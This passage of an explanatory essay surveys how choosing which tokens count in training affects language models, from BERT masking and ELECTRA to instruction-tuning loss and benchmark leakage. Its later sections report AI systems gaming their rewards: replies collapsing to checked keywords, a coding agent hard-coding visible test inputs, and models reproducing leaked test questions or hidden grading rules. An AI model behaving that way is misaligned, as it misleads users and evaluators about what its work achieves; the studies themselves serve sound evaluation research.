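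With little data, naive Bayes has an advantage because it only needs to estimate how often each feature occurs in each class. By Ng and Jordan's argument, with n features, about 50 × ln(80n) examples of each class are enough to estimate every frequency to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. That is about 450 examples for 100 features and 680 for 10,000. Logistic regression may need a number of examples proportional to n. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2023) reached the same figure for the loss function people use in practice to fit logistic regression.

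Small errors in thousands of weights could add up, so a classifier with accurate frequencies can still misclassify. But if a fixed share of the features is informative, the total that decides the class also grows in proportion to the number of features, n, and usually lies far enough from zero that the errors don't change the answer. Ng and Jordan proved that, under conditions like these, naive Bayes gets close to its own final error rate after a number of examples proportional to log n.

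They tested this on 15 public datasets, including medical records, handwritten digits and voting records, and averaged each result over 1,000 random splits of the data. As predicted, naive Bayes tended to lead when examples were few, then logistic regression caught up and often overtook it. On a few datasets, mostly very small ones, it never caught up. Xue and Titterington, in *Comment on “On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers”*, ran further experiments and simulations and doubted that the two phases are reliable. *Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) still uses the original conclusion and predicts that naive Bayes will win only on small samples.

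Naive Bayes's independence assumption probably contributes more to its quick start than the extra training signal from the features does. The statistician Bradley Efron had earlier compared logistic regression with a method that also models the inputs but estimates how they vary together. He found only a slight difference in how efficiently the two use data. Ng and Jordan explain that the method that models the inputs in Efron's comparison needs about n examples before it works at all. Modelling the inputs therefore saves data when the learner makes a simple assumption about them, but the same assumption reduces accuracy later if it is wrong.

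### A symbol that marks the scored words

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) used masked language modelling, which trains a network to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. The network can't usefully predict every word, because the answers would be in its input, so BERT picks 15% of the tokens at random and scores only those. The simplest way to hide a token is to replace it with a special mask symbol, so the network can identify which positions will be scored.

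The mask never appears in ordinary text, so a network that learns to work only at masks may be poorly prepared for real use. Devlin and colleagues therefore replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with the mask and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. The network must predict the original token in all three cases. They argued that because the network can't tell which ordinary-looking tokens will be scored or which have been replaced, it has to keep a useful representation of every token. This is the argument for hidden scoring, applied to a network. In a text of 512 tokens, about 77 are scored. About 61 of these are masks, and the other 15 are among the 451 tokens that look ordinary, so each ordinary-looking token has about a 3.4% chance of being scored.

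Devlin and colleagues compared several mixtures on two tasks: judging how two sentences are logically related and finding names in a text. For the name-finding task, they either trained the whole network further on the task (fine-tuning) or froze it and used its representations unchanged.

| What replaced the chosen tokens | Sentence pairs, fine-tuned | Names, fine-tuned | Names, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
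| Always the mask | 84.3 | 94.9 | 94.0 |
| Mostly the mask, with a tenth unchanged and a tenth random (BERT's mixture) | 84.2 | 95.4 | 94.9 |
| Mostly the mask, with a fifth unchanged | 84.4 | 95.2 | 94.7 |
| Always a random token | 83.6 | 94.9 | 94.6 |

The last column comes closest to measuring off-subset performance, because the frozen network must represent every visible word, and a mask-only network was never trained to predict anything at those words. Using only masks lowered the score in that column by 0.9 points. The drop was 0.5 points with fine-tuning, and there was no drop on the sentence pairs.

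Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?*, later tested the 80/10/10 mixture on a network of 354 million parameters with 40% of tokens chosen. Masking every chosen token scored 0.2 to 0.4 points higher on four of five tasks, and they recommended dropping the mixture. But they fine-tuned the network on every task, and Devlin and colleagues had also found little benefit from the mixture after fine-tuning on sentence pairs. The two studies are compatible if hiding the scored positions mainly helps when the network is used without further training.

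Masking normally ties the amount of text hidden from the network to the number of tokens scored. Wettig and colleagues also separated the two. The averages below cover the same five tasks.

| Tokens masked | Tokens scored | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 89.0 |
| 40% | 20% | 88.5 |
| 20% | 20% | 88.7 |
| 20% | 40% | 89.5 |
| 5% | 40% | 90.0 |

The networks in the top two rows differ only in the amount of training signal. Both were trained on equally corrupted text, but one was scored on half as many predictions and did half a point worse. Only half of its masked tokens were scored, but any of them might have been, so training still favoured predicting them all. Neglect of the unscored tokens is therefore unlikely to explain the worse result.

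The bottom two rows are harder to interpret because some of the gain may come from extra computation. To score more tokens than they masked, Wettig and colleagues ran each text through the network several times with different tokens masked (eight times in the last row). They also did only one pre-training run for each setting, so differences of a few tenths of a point are uncertain.

A network's score on the masked tokens was a poor measure of its usefulness. With 80% of tokens masked, the network predicted them very badly, with a perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely words it was choosing between) of 1,141, compared with 17.7 at the usual 15%. Yet after fine-tuning it scored 80.8 on the sentence pairs, compared with 84.2 for the network trained at 15%.

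### Scoring 15% of tokens or all of them

BERT learns from only 15% of the tokens it reads, which seems wasteful. Devlin and colleagues found that BERT took slightly longer to converge than a network that predicts every word from left to right, although it was more accurate almost from the start. In *ELECTRA*, Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020) looked for a way to score every token while still using the context on both sides.

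In this method, a small network called the generator fills the masked positions with plausible words. It might turn "the pilot landed the plane" into "the pilot boarded the plane". The main network takes the altered text and classifies each token as original or replaced. After training, the developer discards the generator.

This changes several things at once, so Clark and colleagues also trained three networks that lie between BERT and ELECTRA. The scores are averages on GLUE, a collection of language understanding tasks.

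| Network | What it predicts | Tokens scored | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | The original token, mostly at masks | 15% | 82.2 |
| Replace MLM | The original token, at positions the generator filled | 15% | 82.4 |
| ELECTRA 15% | Whether the token is original | 15% | 82.4 |
| All-Tokens MLM | The original token | 100% | 84.3 |
| ELECTRA | Whether the token is original | 100% | 85.0 |

Most of ELECTRA's lead over BERT comes from the extra training signal it gets by scoring every token instead of 15% of them. This added 2.6 points when the task was to spot replaced tokens and 1.9 when it was to restore the originals. Replacing the mask with plausible words, which hides the scored positions, added only 0.2 points by itself. BERT already hid some of these positions by not masking every scored token, so the full effect of hiding them may be larger.

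For a network to learn from all its input, a developer has to hide which tokens have changed as well as score every token. Clark and colleagues point out that if the mask symbols were visible, a network scored on every token could copy the other 85% from its input and would learn nothing from them. When the replacements look like ordinary words, the network has to check every position to determine whether to copy the token there.

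Which 15% of tokens are scored also seems to matter. When Clark and colleagues scored a separate random 15% instead of the tokens that had been masked, the network did slightly worse. That sample is mostly unchanged words, and the network probably learns less from them.

ELECTRA's lead was larger in small networks. With 14 million parameters, it scored 79.9 to BERT's 75.1. It stayed ahead when both had trained until they stopped improving, so faster learning can't be the whole explanation. Clark and colleagues suspect that a small network benefits from an easier question because it no longer has to give a probability for every word in the vocabulary.

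### Capacity reserved for the mask

Showing a network the scored positions can also use up part of its capacity. BERT-style networks represent each token as a list of numbers, 768 in the standard size. Meng, Krishnan and colleagues (2023) found in *Representation Deficiency in Masked Language Modeling* that the network uses some of these numbers only to represent the mask symbol, which marks scored positions.

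They ran about five million tokens through RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, once with 15% of tokens masked and once without masks. For each layer, they counted the dimensions needed to capture 90% of the variation in the representations. The count was generally lower for text without masks, and the gap was wider in the deeper layers. Part of the network therefore goes almost unused when it processes text without masks.

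In Meng and colleagues' explanation, the masks take up few dimensions at the input because they differ only in position. By the last layer, they need many dimensions to represent thousands of different words. Meng and colleagues prove that if the masks never used any dimensions that real words don't also use, self-attention, the mechanism by which tokens draw information from one another, would push all the representations towards a single direction over successive layers. The masks could not then represent different words, so in some layer they must have dimensions of their own. The proof leaves out other parts of the network that could counteract this effect, so the measurements are needed to support it.

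Meng and colleagues fix this by deleting the masked positions from the main network's input. A small second network, which the developer later discards, makes the predictions from the main network's output and the masks. The loss still covers the same share of tokens, so the amount of training signal does not change, but the main network no longer represents the scored positions.

On the same data, this raised the GLUE score from 85.2 to 86.1 and the share of exact answers on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, from 78.3% to 81.1%. The second network doesn't explain the gain, because adding it while leaving the masks in the main network gave a GLUE score of 85.1. Replacing the masks with random real words also gave 85.1. Random words free the reserved dimensions but fill the text with errors, which shows why BERT's designers could not replace every scored word with a random one.

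Masked diffusion language models use the same kind of mask. They write text by starting from a row of masks and filling them in over several steps. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe an eight-billion-parameter model of this type in *Large Language Diffusion Models*. For each training text, they draw a masking rate t between 0 and 1, mask each token with probability t, and score only the masked tokens. They then divide the loss by t. In a text of 100 tokens, a rate of 0.1 leaves about ten scored tokens that count ten times each, while a rate of 0.5 leaves about 50 that count twice. Dividing by t gives every token the same expected weight, and it is the same correction that the teaching assistant in an earlier section used when marking one exam question at random. The model's input also contains masks when it generates text, so the mismatch that worried BERT's designers largely disappears.

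### Scoring prompts as well as responses

Most chatbots generate text from left to right, and such models can be scored on every token without any masks. In instruction tuning, developers train a model on prompts paired with example responses, and they usually score only the responses. The format shows where the response begins, so the model can distinguish scored tokens from unscored ones. Leaving the prompts unscored seems sensible, since users will write those.

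Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, tested this practice mainly on Llama-2-7B. They trained the model on each of seven datasets, with and without the prompts in the loss. Their measures included its average score on 18 standard language tasks and how often a judge model preferred its responses to those of an older OpenAI model. The table gives the results for four of the datasets.

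| Training data | Tasks, responses scored | Tasks, prompts scored too | Preferred, responses scored | Preferred, prompts scored too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly, 9,229 examples | 45.5 | 48.0 | 21.5% | 30.8% |
| MMLU Chat, 13,533 examples | 47.2 | 47.8 | 4.4% | 9.8% |
| BBH ICL, 13,533 examples | 48.3 | 49.2 | 36.2% | 44.2% |
| LIMA, 1,030 examples | 48.8 | 49.6 | 33.1% | 32.9% |

Scoring the prompts raised the average task score on all seven datasets, by a mean of 1.4 points. But the model had scored 49.3 before any instruction tuning, and on six of the seven datasets scoring the prompts only reduced the drop from that score. On the Dolly data, for example, training on responses alone lowered the score by 3.8 points, and scoring the prompts as well reduced the drop to 1.3. The tasks mostly test abilities that the training responses don't exercise, so they measure off-subset performance,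 which response-only training clearly harmed.

The model scored only on responses had learned its training responses too closely. Its average loss on LIMA's responses was 1.37, lower than the 1.45 of the model that was also scored on prompts, but its loss on responses from another dataset was higher, at 1.32 against 1.17. Shi and colleagues measured both losses on responses alone, so these figures don't measure how well either model predicted prompts. Scoring prompts as well helped most when prompts were long, responses were short and examples were few, as one would expect if response-only training gave the model too little to learn from.

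They also tried penalising the model for moving away from its original predictions. On the Dolly data this kept the task average at 49.3, but the share of responses that a judge preferred to GPT-4's fell from 2.28% to 0.04%. The model kept its old abilities because it failed to learn the new one. Scoring the prompts must therefore do more than keep the model's predictions close to the original ones.

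In *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024) gave each prompt token a weight between 0 and 1 in the training loss, and each response token a weight of 1. They tried ten prompt weights on two seven-billion-parameter Llama models and three datasets, and tested every model on 13 benchmarks. The prompt weight had no clear effect for the two datasets whose responses were several times longer than their prompts.

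With the third dataset, the model did the reverse of the usual task and guessed the prompt from the response. The inputs averaged 179 tokens and the targets only 15, so the usual practice of scoring only the targets would cover about 8% of the text. Here the weight on the inputs mattered, and the fitted curve put its best value at about 0.24. At that value, the inputs still account for three-quarters of the total weight because they are much longer. The gain was as much as 20 percentage points on tests that call for long responses, where a weight near 1 worked best, and less than two points on multiple-choice questions and short responses.

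OpenAI used to offer a similar setting with a default of 0.01, and said it could stabilise training when responses are short. Huerta-Enochian and Ko found that small weights made the training loss less stable, so stability is an unlikely explanation. Small weights kept the model closer to its original parameters, and larger ones made it memorise less. With weights up to about 0.1, the models could reproduce most of their training targets. Four standard ways of preventing overfitting did not perform as well as the best prompt weights. Every result comes from a single random seed.

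Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) trained 525 models for the largest follow-up, *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*. They used three datasets and five base models with one to eight billion parameters, and varied how heavily the loss weighted prompts and responses. Scoring only the responses never gave the best average across their five benchmarks, and scoring everything equally did so in only one of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The best weights beat the usual practice by 6.55% on average, though nine of the 15 gains were below 5% and the other six were above 10%.

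That average is probably too optimistic. Chatterjee and colleagues chose the best of many weightings on the same benchmarks they used to report the gain, and some weightings would have come out ahead by luck. Scoring prompts also doesn't account for all of the gain. Counting each benchmark separately, the best prompt weight was zero in 32 of 75 cases. A full response weight was best in only 18 of the 75, so in at least 14 cases the best setting ignored the prompts and only lowered the weight on responses. This changes the size of the loss but not which tokens it covers, and may work much like training more gently.

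They also found that training on the prompts alone often made a model better at following instructions than the original, even though the responses were not scored. Prompts and responses evidently have enough in common that a model can improve on one by learning the other, as with the paired questions in the section on scoring rules.

### Scoring only the tokens worth learning

Adding prompts to the loss gives a model more signal. In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) instead removed tokens from the loss to reduce noise. They first trained a reference model on text they considered high quality. For each token in a larger collection, they subtracted the reference model's loss from the loss of the model in training, and scored only the tokens with the largest differences.

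Suppose a token has a loss of 3 for the model in training and 1 for the reference model. The difference of 2 suggests that the model still has something to learn from that token. A random serial number might have a loss of 8 for both models, and an easy word a loss of 0.1 for both. The difference is zero in each case, so neither token counts toward the training loss.

Scoring only the selected tokens raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points on nine mathematics tasks, compared with scoring every token, when the model was trained on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text. With 80 billion tokens of general text, the average improvement over 15 tasks was 6.8%. The model can't have gained by concentrating on the scored positions, because the selection depends on the next token, which the model hasn't yet seen. Less noise is one possible explanation, but the reference model also steers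 training towards the kind of text it learned from, so part of the gain on mathematics may come from choosing material that resembles the tests.

Selecting tokens after seeing them also means that a proper scoring rule is no longer guaranteed to reward accurate probabilities, because whether a prediction is scored depends on the outcome. Suppose a phrase is followed by one word 90% of the time and by a rarer word otherwise. If the selection always dropped the rarer word, the model would minimise its loss by giving the common word a probability of 100%. Rho-1's method limits this distortion. As the model's probability for the rarer word falls below the reference model's, the difference between their losses grows, and the word becomes more likely to be scored again. The model's probabilities for the tokens it skips therefore depend partly on how good the reference model is.

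## Language models trained with knowledge of the test

Developers of language models choose which tokens count in the training loss, and they usually also know which public benchmarks other people will use to judge the model. Training that targets those benchmarks can raise the model's scores on them, and so can test leakage. Their effect on anything the benchmarks don't score is harder to determine, and only a few studies have measured it.

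### The same practice for every model

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, asked how much of the progress on two well-known benchmarks came from practice at the test task. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions about world knowledge, and GSM8K of mathematical problems that take several steps. They tested 56 base models, which have not yet had the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, so a fair comparison had to allow for size. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated the computation behind each model as

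6 × parameters × training tokens

and fitted a curve in which accuracy stays at the level of guessing up to some amount of computation, then rises with its logarithm. The curve also allowed models trained after November 2023 a fixed bonus. They chose that date because developers' reports from late 2023 onwards began to mention practices such as mixing instruction data into the main training run, or choosing training data by its effect on benchmark scores.

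For the same amount of computation, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained all 56 models on the same practice material, about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, and tested them again. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on each benchmark, too little to distinguish from zero. The older models gained much more from the practice, and many that had scored at chance level improved by more than ten points.

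Accuracy followed computation even more closely after the practice than before it, so the practice doesn't seem to have hidden real differences in ability by pushing every model to the same limit. Large models still beat small ones, and only the gap between old and new models disappeared.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also created such a gap themselves, using only the older models. They trained copies of these models on the practice material for one pass and compared them with the originals. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly larger leads than the newer models had. After both groups were trained further on the practice material, the difference was 0.6 points. But the copies had also received extra data, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the task.

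Practice also changed the evidence for "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly once a model is big enough. Without practice, small models score no better than chance on MMLU, so they seem to lack the ability altogether. With more practice, accuracy began to rise at smaller model sizes, until small models' results were enough to predict how larger ones would do.

### Same questions, different format

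Newer models might have done well on MMLU because they had memorised its questions. To check, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the models on ARC, which has school-level questions, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense. Evaluators normally run both without showing the model a list of options. They calculate the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the question, and count the most probable as its choice. Tested this way, the newer models had no significant lead over the older ones.

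The researchers then rewrote the same questions in the style of MMLU, with all four options listed. On this version, the newer models led by about as much as they had on MMLU, and practice again removed the lead. The questions and answers were the same in both versions, so memorising them should have helped in both. The newer models had apparently learned how to answer multiple-choice questions, a skill that models can be trained in when a test's format is public.

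The ARC and HellaSwag results also give a first hint about performance outside the scored subset. Practice at multiple choice had not made the newer models noticeably worse than the older ones at answering without listed options. But both benchmarks consist of short questions with a right answer, as do the five others on which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same problem, so a loss in writing or conversation, for example, could have gone unnoticed. Any such loss need not be large, since three passes through 30 million tokens were enough to close the gap on MMLU, which is very little computation compared with a model's main training.

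### Practice without the answers

Giving every model the same practice requires suitable material, and the choice affects their scores. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, and its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. They therefore let models practise on the benchmark's own questions while withholding nearly all the answers.

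One method uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts questions and training reinforces the attempts that earn a reward. The model first trains on a single question with a known answer, to learn the format. It then attempts each of the other questions several times, and an attempt earns a reward if it agrees with the most common answer. If five of eight attempts give 42, those five earn the reward whether or not 42 is correct. As in transductive learning, this second stage uses the questions but not their correct answers.

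Wang and Heckel applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, and to several published models that other researchers had fine-tuned from it to reason better. In the published results, the fine-tuned models scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. After all of them had practised on the test questions, the gap nearly vanished, and the base model beat several of the fine-tuned ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on the output of a much stronger model, kept its lead. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a model something that practice on the test questions doesn't, but most of these methods seem to have taught little beyond familiarity with this sort of test.

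Wang and Heckel checked whether the models were overfitting to the questions they practised on by letting them practise on a random half of the problems and testing them on the other half. Accuracy on the two halves was almost the same, so the improvement carried over to new problems of the same kind. The check doesn't show whether it would carry over to a different kind of problem. It also doesn't show whether the base model already had the ability or picked it up quickly during practice, and "familiarity" accurately describes only the first case.

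Two other results support the familiarity explanation. Before practice, the same models ranked quite differently on two benchmarks of mathematical problems, but afterwards the rankings were much more alike. On a benchmark of diagnosing hospital patients from their history and test results, base models did poorly at first but reached an accuracy comparable to doctors' after practice. A model's score can understate or overstate its ability, depending on how well it has been prepared for the test.

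### Rewards that leave out part of the task

Goldstein, Belfer and other researchers at AI21 Labs looked for damage that the test doesn't measure. Instruction-following benchmarks usually check requirements that a simple program can verify, such as whether a reply uses a certain word three times. A public training set called IFTrain uses the same kind of check as a reward for reinforcement learning. If a user asks for a recipe in lower case, the program checks only whether the letters are lower case, so a reply can earn the full reward without containing a recipe.

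Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, trained the seven-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain. The reward had reached its maximum by step 180. By then, the median length of the model's replies to a separate set of prompts had fallen from 114 words to 28.5, and by step 390 it was 18. Some replies consisted only of the words the program was checking for. Later ones included empty headings and a single phrase repeated many times.

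For comparison, Goldstein and colleagues built LIFT-Train, a training set in which each task is to write a document on a given topic. Most tasks include an outline with requirements for individual sections. Some requirements are simple checks, but others concern content, and another language model judges whether the text meets those. A reply that gets all the formatting right but says nothing useful scores almost zero. The table shows scores out of 100 after 180 steps of training on each set.

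| Benchmark | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (simple checks) | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench (simple checks) | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench (documents) | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF (outside benchmark) | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench (outside benchmark) | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

IFTrain raised scores on the two benchmarks it imitates and lowered them on the two outside benchmarks, which also score content. The losses of 1.8 and 0.8 points could be due to chance, but the shrinking replies are much stronger evidence of harm. Limited capacity is an unlikely cause, because a model of this size could already write full replies. It could have kept writing them while satisfying the checks, but the reward did not encourage this.

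The better reward prevented the collapse, but LIFT-Train added less than one point on each outside benchmark, compared with 40 points on its own. Part of the 40-point gain may come from learning what the judge scores highly, since the same scoring method produces both the reward and the benchmark score. The judge's F1 score against human ratings is 0.73, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

The two training sets also differ in format and topics, so Goldstein and colleagues tried a version of LIFT-Train without outlines, whose prompts look much more like IFTrain's. The replies stayed at a healthy length, which suggests that the content requirements are the important difference, although the topics still differed.

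They also measured how well training on one format carries over to another, using a larger model, Qwen3-32B. On tasks without an outline, it scored 60.4 before training, 80.5 after training only on tasks with outlines, and 89.6 after training on both kinds. On tasks with outlines, it scored 69.1 before training, 79.8 after training only on tasks without outlines, and 91.9 after training on both. Training only with outlines therefore gave about two-thirds of the gain that training on both kinds gave on tasks without them, while training only without outlines gave a little under half of the gain on tasks with them. Knowing the format of the test made a difference even though the rewards covered the whole task in every case.

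### Visible and held-out software tests

A model can also learn about the scoring while it works. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, often receive automated tests and revise their code until it passes. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, each with a written specification and visible tests, and scored the finished programs on a second set of tests that the agents never saw.

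The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the held-out tests combine features as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that it can join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups. A held-out test asks for all three in a single query. The specification covers every combination tested, and a reference program passes both sets. Zhao and colleagues measure gaming of the tests, or reward hacking, by the gap

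share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed.

Every model tested could pass nearly all the visible tests. Held-out results varied much more, and the gap between visible and held-out scores was larger for weaker models and longer programs. For reference programs under 10,000 lines, the largest gap was 21 points. Above 25,000 lines it reached 100 points, because one agent passed every visible test and no held-out ones. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in length, though length explains only about a fifth of the variation.

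Some of this was plainly gaming. One agent that was supposed to write a compiler, a program that translates code for a computer to run, produced 2,900 lines that looked up the visible tests' inputs in a stored table. But many failures were less blatant. Agents often built features that each worked alone but didn't share information with one another. An honest programmer with too few tests would leave the same bugs, so a gap of this sort can arise without any attempt to cheat. Suppose each feature passes its visible test but works in only 95% of the situations where a real program would use it. A test that combines five such features then passes 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time, a gap of 23 points.

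When Zhao and colleagues let agents keep revising their programs, the typical gap never reached zero and the worst gaps often grew. They tested three search methods, one that explores several versions in parallel branches and two that improve a single version step by step. With the agent Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 points under all three. The best method differed between Codex and OpenCode, and the one that left the largest gap for Codex was among the better ones for OpenCode.

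SpecBench shows that the visible score greatly overstates how well a program works. It doesn't show that seeing the visible tests made the programs worse, because no agent worked from the specification alone. Such an agent might have failed more of both the visible and the held-out tests. The gaps between visible and held-out scores grew during longer searches, but that doesn't show it either, since a gap can widen when the visible score rises, even if the held-out score doesn't fall.

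### Specialising for one question at a time

Test-time training shows that adapting to a known question can also be harmless. In Hübotter and colleagues' image experiment, the refitted layers performed poorly on other handwritten digits, but this didn't affect the results because each layer was used only on the image it was made for. Wang and Heckel mention a related proposal by Hübotter and others to improve language models at test time with reinforcement learning on a curriculum of tasks.

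The model trained on IFTrain had to answer everyone's questions after specialising, and a program built for SpecBench has to serve users whose needs go beyond the visible tests. With test-time training, each specialised copy answers only one question. This takes more computation, since a thousand different questions need a thousand rounds of training.

The training signal also differs. Hübotter and colleagues trained on correctly labelled images, so improving on them meant improving at the actual task. If the researchers had instead rewarded some easily checked property of the answer, a temporary copy could have gone wrong as the IFTrain model did. Discarding the copy protects the answers to other questions, but the answer to the current one still depends on the quality of the training signal.

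### Small changes to familiar tasks

Outsiders rarely know what a company trained its model on, so they look for signs of specialisation in the finished model. One way is to change a familiar test slightly and see whether the score falls. In October 2026, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published MaxxBench, which does this for coding agents. It alters the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and adjusts the solutions and tests to match. One kind of change requires lower-case file names. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), such changes sharply lowered the scores of many agents.

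DeepSWE's designers tried to prevent leakage. According to Epoch AI, a research group, people wrote the 113 tasks from scratch, and the solutions were never added to the public software projects the tasks concern. A model therefore could not have learned the solutions by reading those projects.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison with two recent Chinese models:

| Model | Original tasks solved | Altered tasks solved | Drop in points | Share of successes lost |
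|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 | 18% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 | 19% |

With 89 tasks and a few attempts at each, the standard error of each drop is roughly four to seven points. Both drops are probably real, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

The paper suggests that the models may have overfitted to the benchmark, but the altered tasks might also just be harder. An extra requirement gives an agent one more thing to get wrong. If the agent overlooked the change in just under a fifth of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, the scores would fall by this much, even if familiarity with the original tasks played no part. *BenchEvolver* (2026), a method that deliberately alters programming problems to make them harder, lowered the success rates of both small and leading models. A drop in scores alone is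 therefore weak evidence of specialisation.

Testing agents that came out before DeepSWE would help separate the two explanations, since they can't have trained for it. If they lost a similar share of their successes, the changes must have made the tasks harder. If only later models lost ground, familiarity would be the better explanation. The replication doesn't allow this comparison because both its models are recent.

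### Which models hold up

Uneven drops tell us more than a drop that affects every model equally. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released a new version of its own benchmark in October 2026. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives these scores on the previous version and the new one:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 83% |
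| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 80% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 48% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 60% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 55% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 52% |

Opus 5.5 and Astra held up much better than the other models. The new tasks are harder, since their reference solutions change 89% more lines of code and the grading is stricter. But if they were harder by the same amount for every model, SWE-2 should have done better. If we treat the scores roughly as chances of success, Opus 5.5's odds fell by about 31%, from 1.20 to 0.83. The same proportional fall in odds would have taken SWE-2 from 50% to about 41%, but it scored 24%.

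This may mean that SWE-2 and the three models below it had specialised more in the old kind of task. But a harder test can also reveal differences in ability that didn't show up on an easier one. If Opus 5.5 and Astra were already better at working on large programs, they would pull ahead when the programs got larger, even if no model had specialised.

Other comparisons have the same ambiguity. In May 2026, VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported that leading companies' models were within about 30 points of one another on an older benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but spread over 70 points on the then-new DeepSWE. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) compared six agents on four obscure programming languages and also found much larger differences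 between them than on ordinary coding benchmarks. The agents were close to full marks on some of the ordinary benchmarks, which left little room for differences.

A test of specialisation therefore needs new tasks that are no harder than the old ones for a model that has seen neither. None of these comparisons establishes that its new tasks meet this condition. They do show that a buyer comparing Opus 5.5 and SWE-2 on the old benchmark would have seen a gap of less than five points, although the gap on larger tasks was more than 20.

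### Test questions in the training data

Evidence of test leakage can be more direct. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives flawed tests and training leakage as the reasons for dropping the benchmark, which the company had published in 2024. But a high score alone can't prove leakage, and even a model that completes a test question when given half of it might have guessed the rest.

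*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses a stricter check for leaked questions on base models. Evaluators usually show a base model a few solved examples, then a test question, and cut it off once it has answered. The auditors let it continue writing. Base models tend to carry on with more questions in the same format, and the auditors compared these with the rest of the benchmark. They counted a test question as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question, any listed options and the reference answer, none of which were in the prompt. The text had to match the benchmark exactly, apart from capitals and spacing.

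Researchers tested whether four models would reproduce questions from 20 benchmarks. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, along with their reference solutions. In one output it reproduced four problems in their original order and copied a misspelling of "example". Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 74% of HumanEval, while the other two models, from DeepSeek and Tencent, reproduced less than 10%. The test can raise false alarms when a benchmark's questions resemble one another. WinoGrande consists of paired sentences that differ by a single word, so a model can produce one from the other, and the test flagged 13% to 14% of the benchmark as leaked for all four models.

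The auditors then calculated an adjusted score by counting every leaked question as wrong while keeping the total number of questions the same. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last. MiMo's fell from 80.0 to 75.0, and the other two models lost less than 1.5 points each.

This adjustment is very harsh, because a model might have solved many of the leaked questions without having seen them. A milder adjustment, also possible with the auditors' figures, scores only the questions that the model did not reproduce. The last column of the table gives the result for ERNIE.

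| Benchmark | Questions leaked | Original score | Leaked questions marked wrong | Score on the other questions alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 100 | 3.7 | 100 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 85.4% | 98.6 | 14.2 | 97 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 80.1% | 91.2 | 17.2 | 86 |

ERNIE did almost as well on the questions it had not reproduced, though only six of those are from HumanEval. It may have been good at these tasks anyway, or it may have seen those questions too without writing them out. The auditors warn that finding no matches doesn't prove the training data were clean. The harsh adjustment shows how much of a score is open to doubt, and the mild one is probably too generous. Measuring what ERNIE can do outside the leaked tests would require new questions of the same kind.

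Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that no leaderboard deserves trust without a published audit, which should include leakage checks, a list of the unstated requirements that its tests assume, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the questions. Companies could run such checks routinely.

### Hidden rules

Leakage can extend to a test's grading rules. In November 2026, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro stated grading rules from the hidden tests of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of computer tasks, as if they were part of its instructions. It did so in 23% of its attempts, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did.

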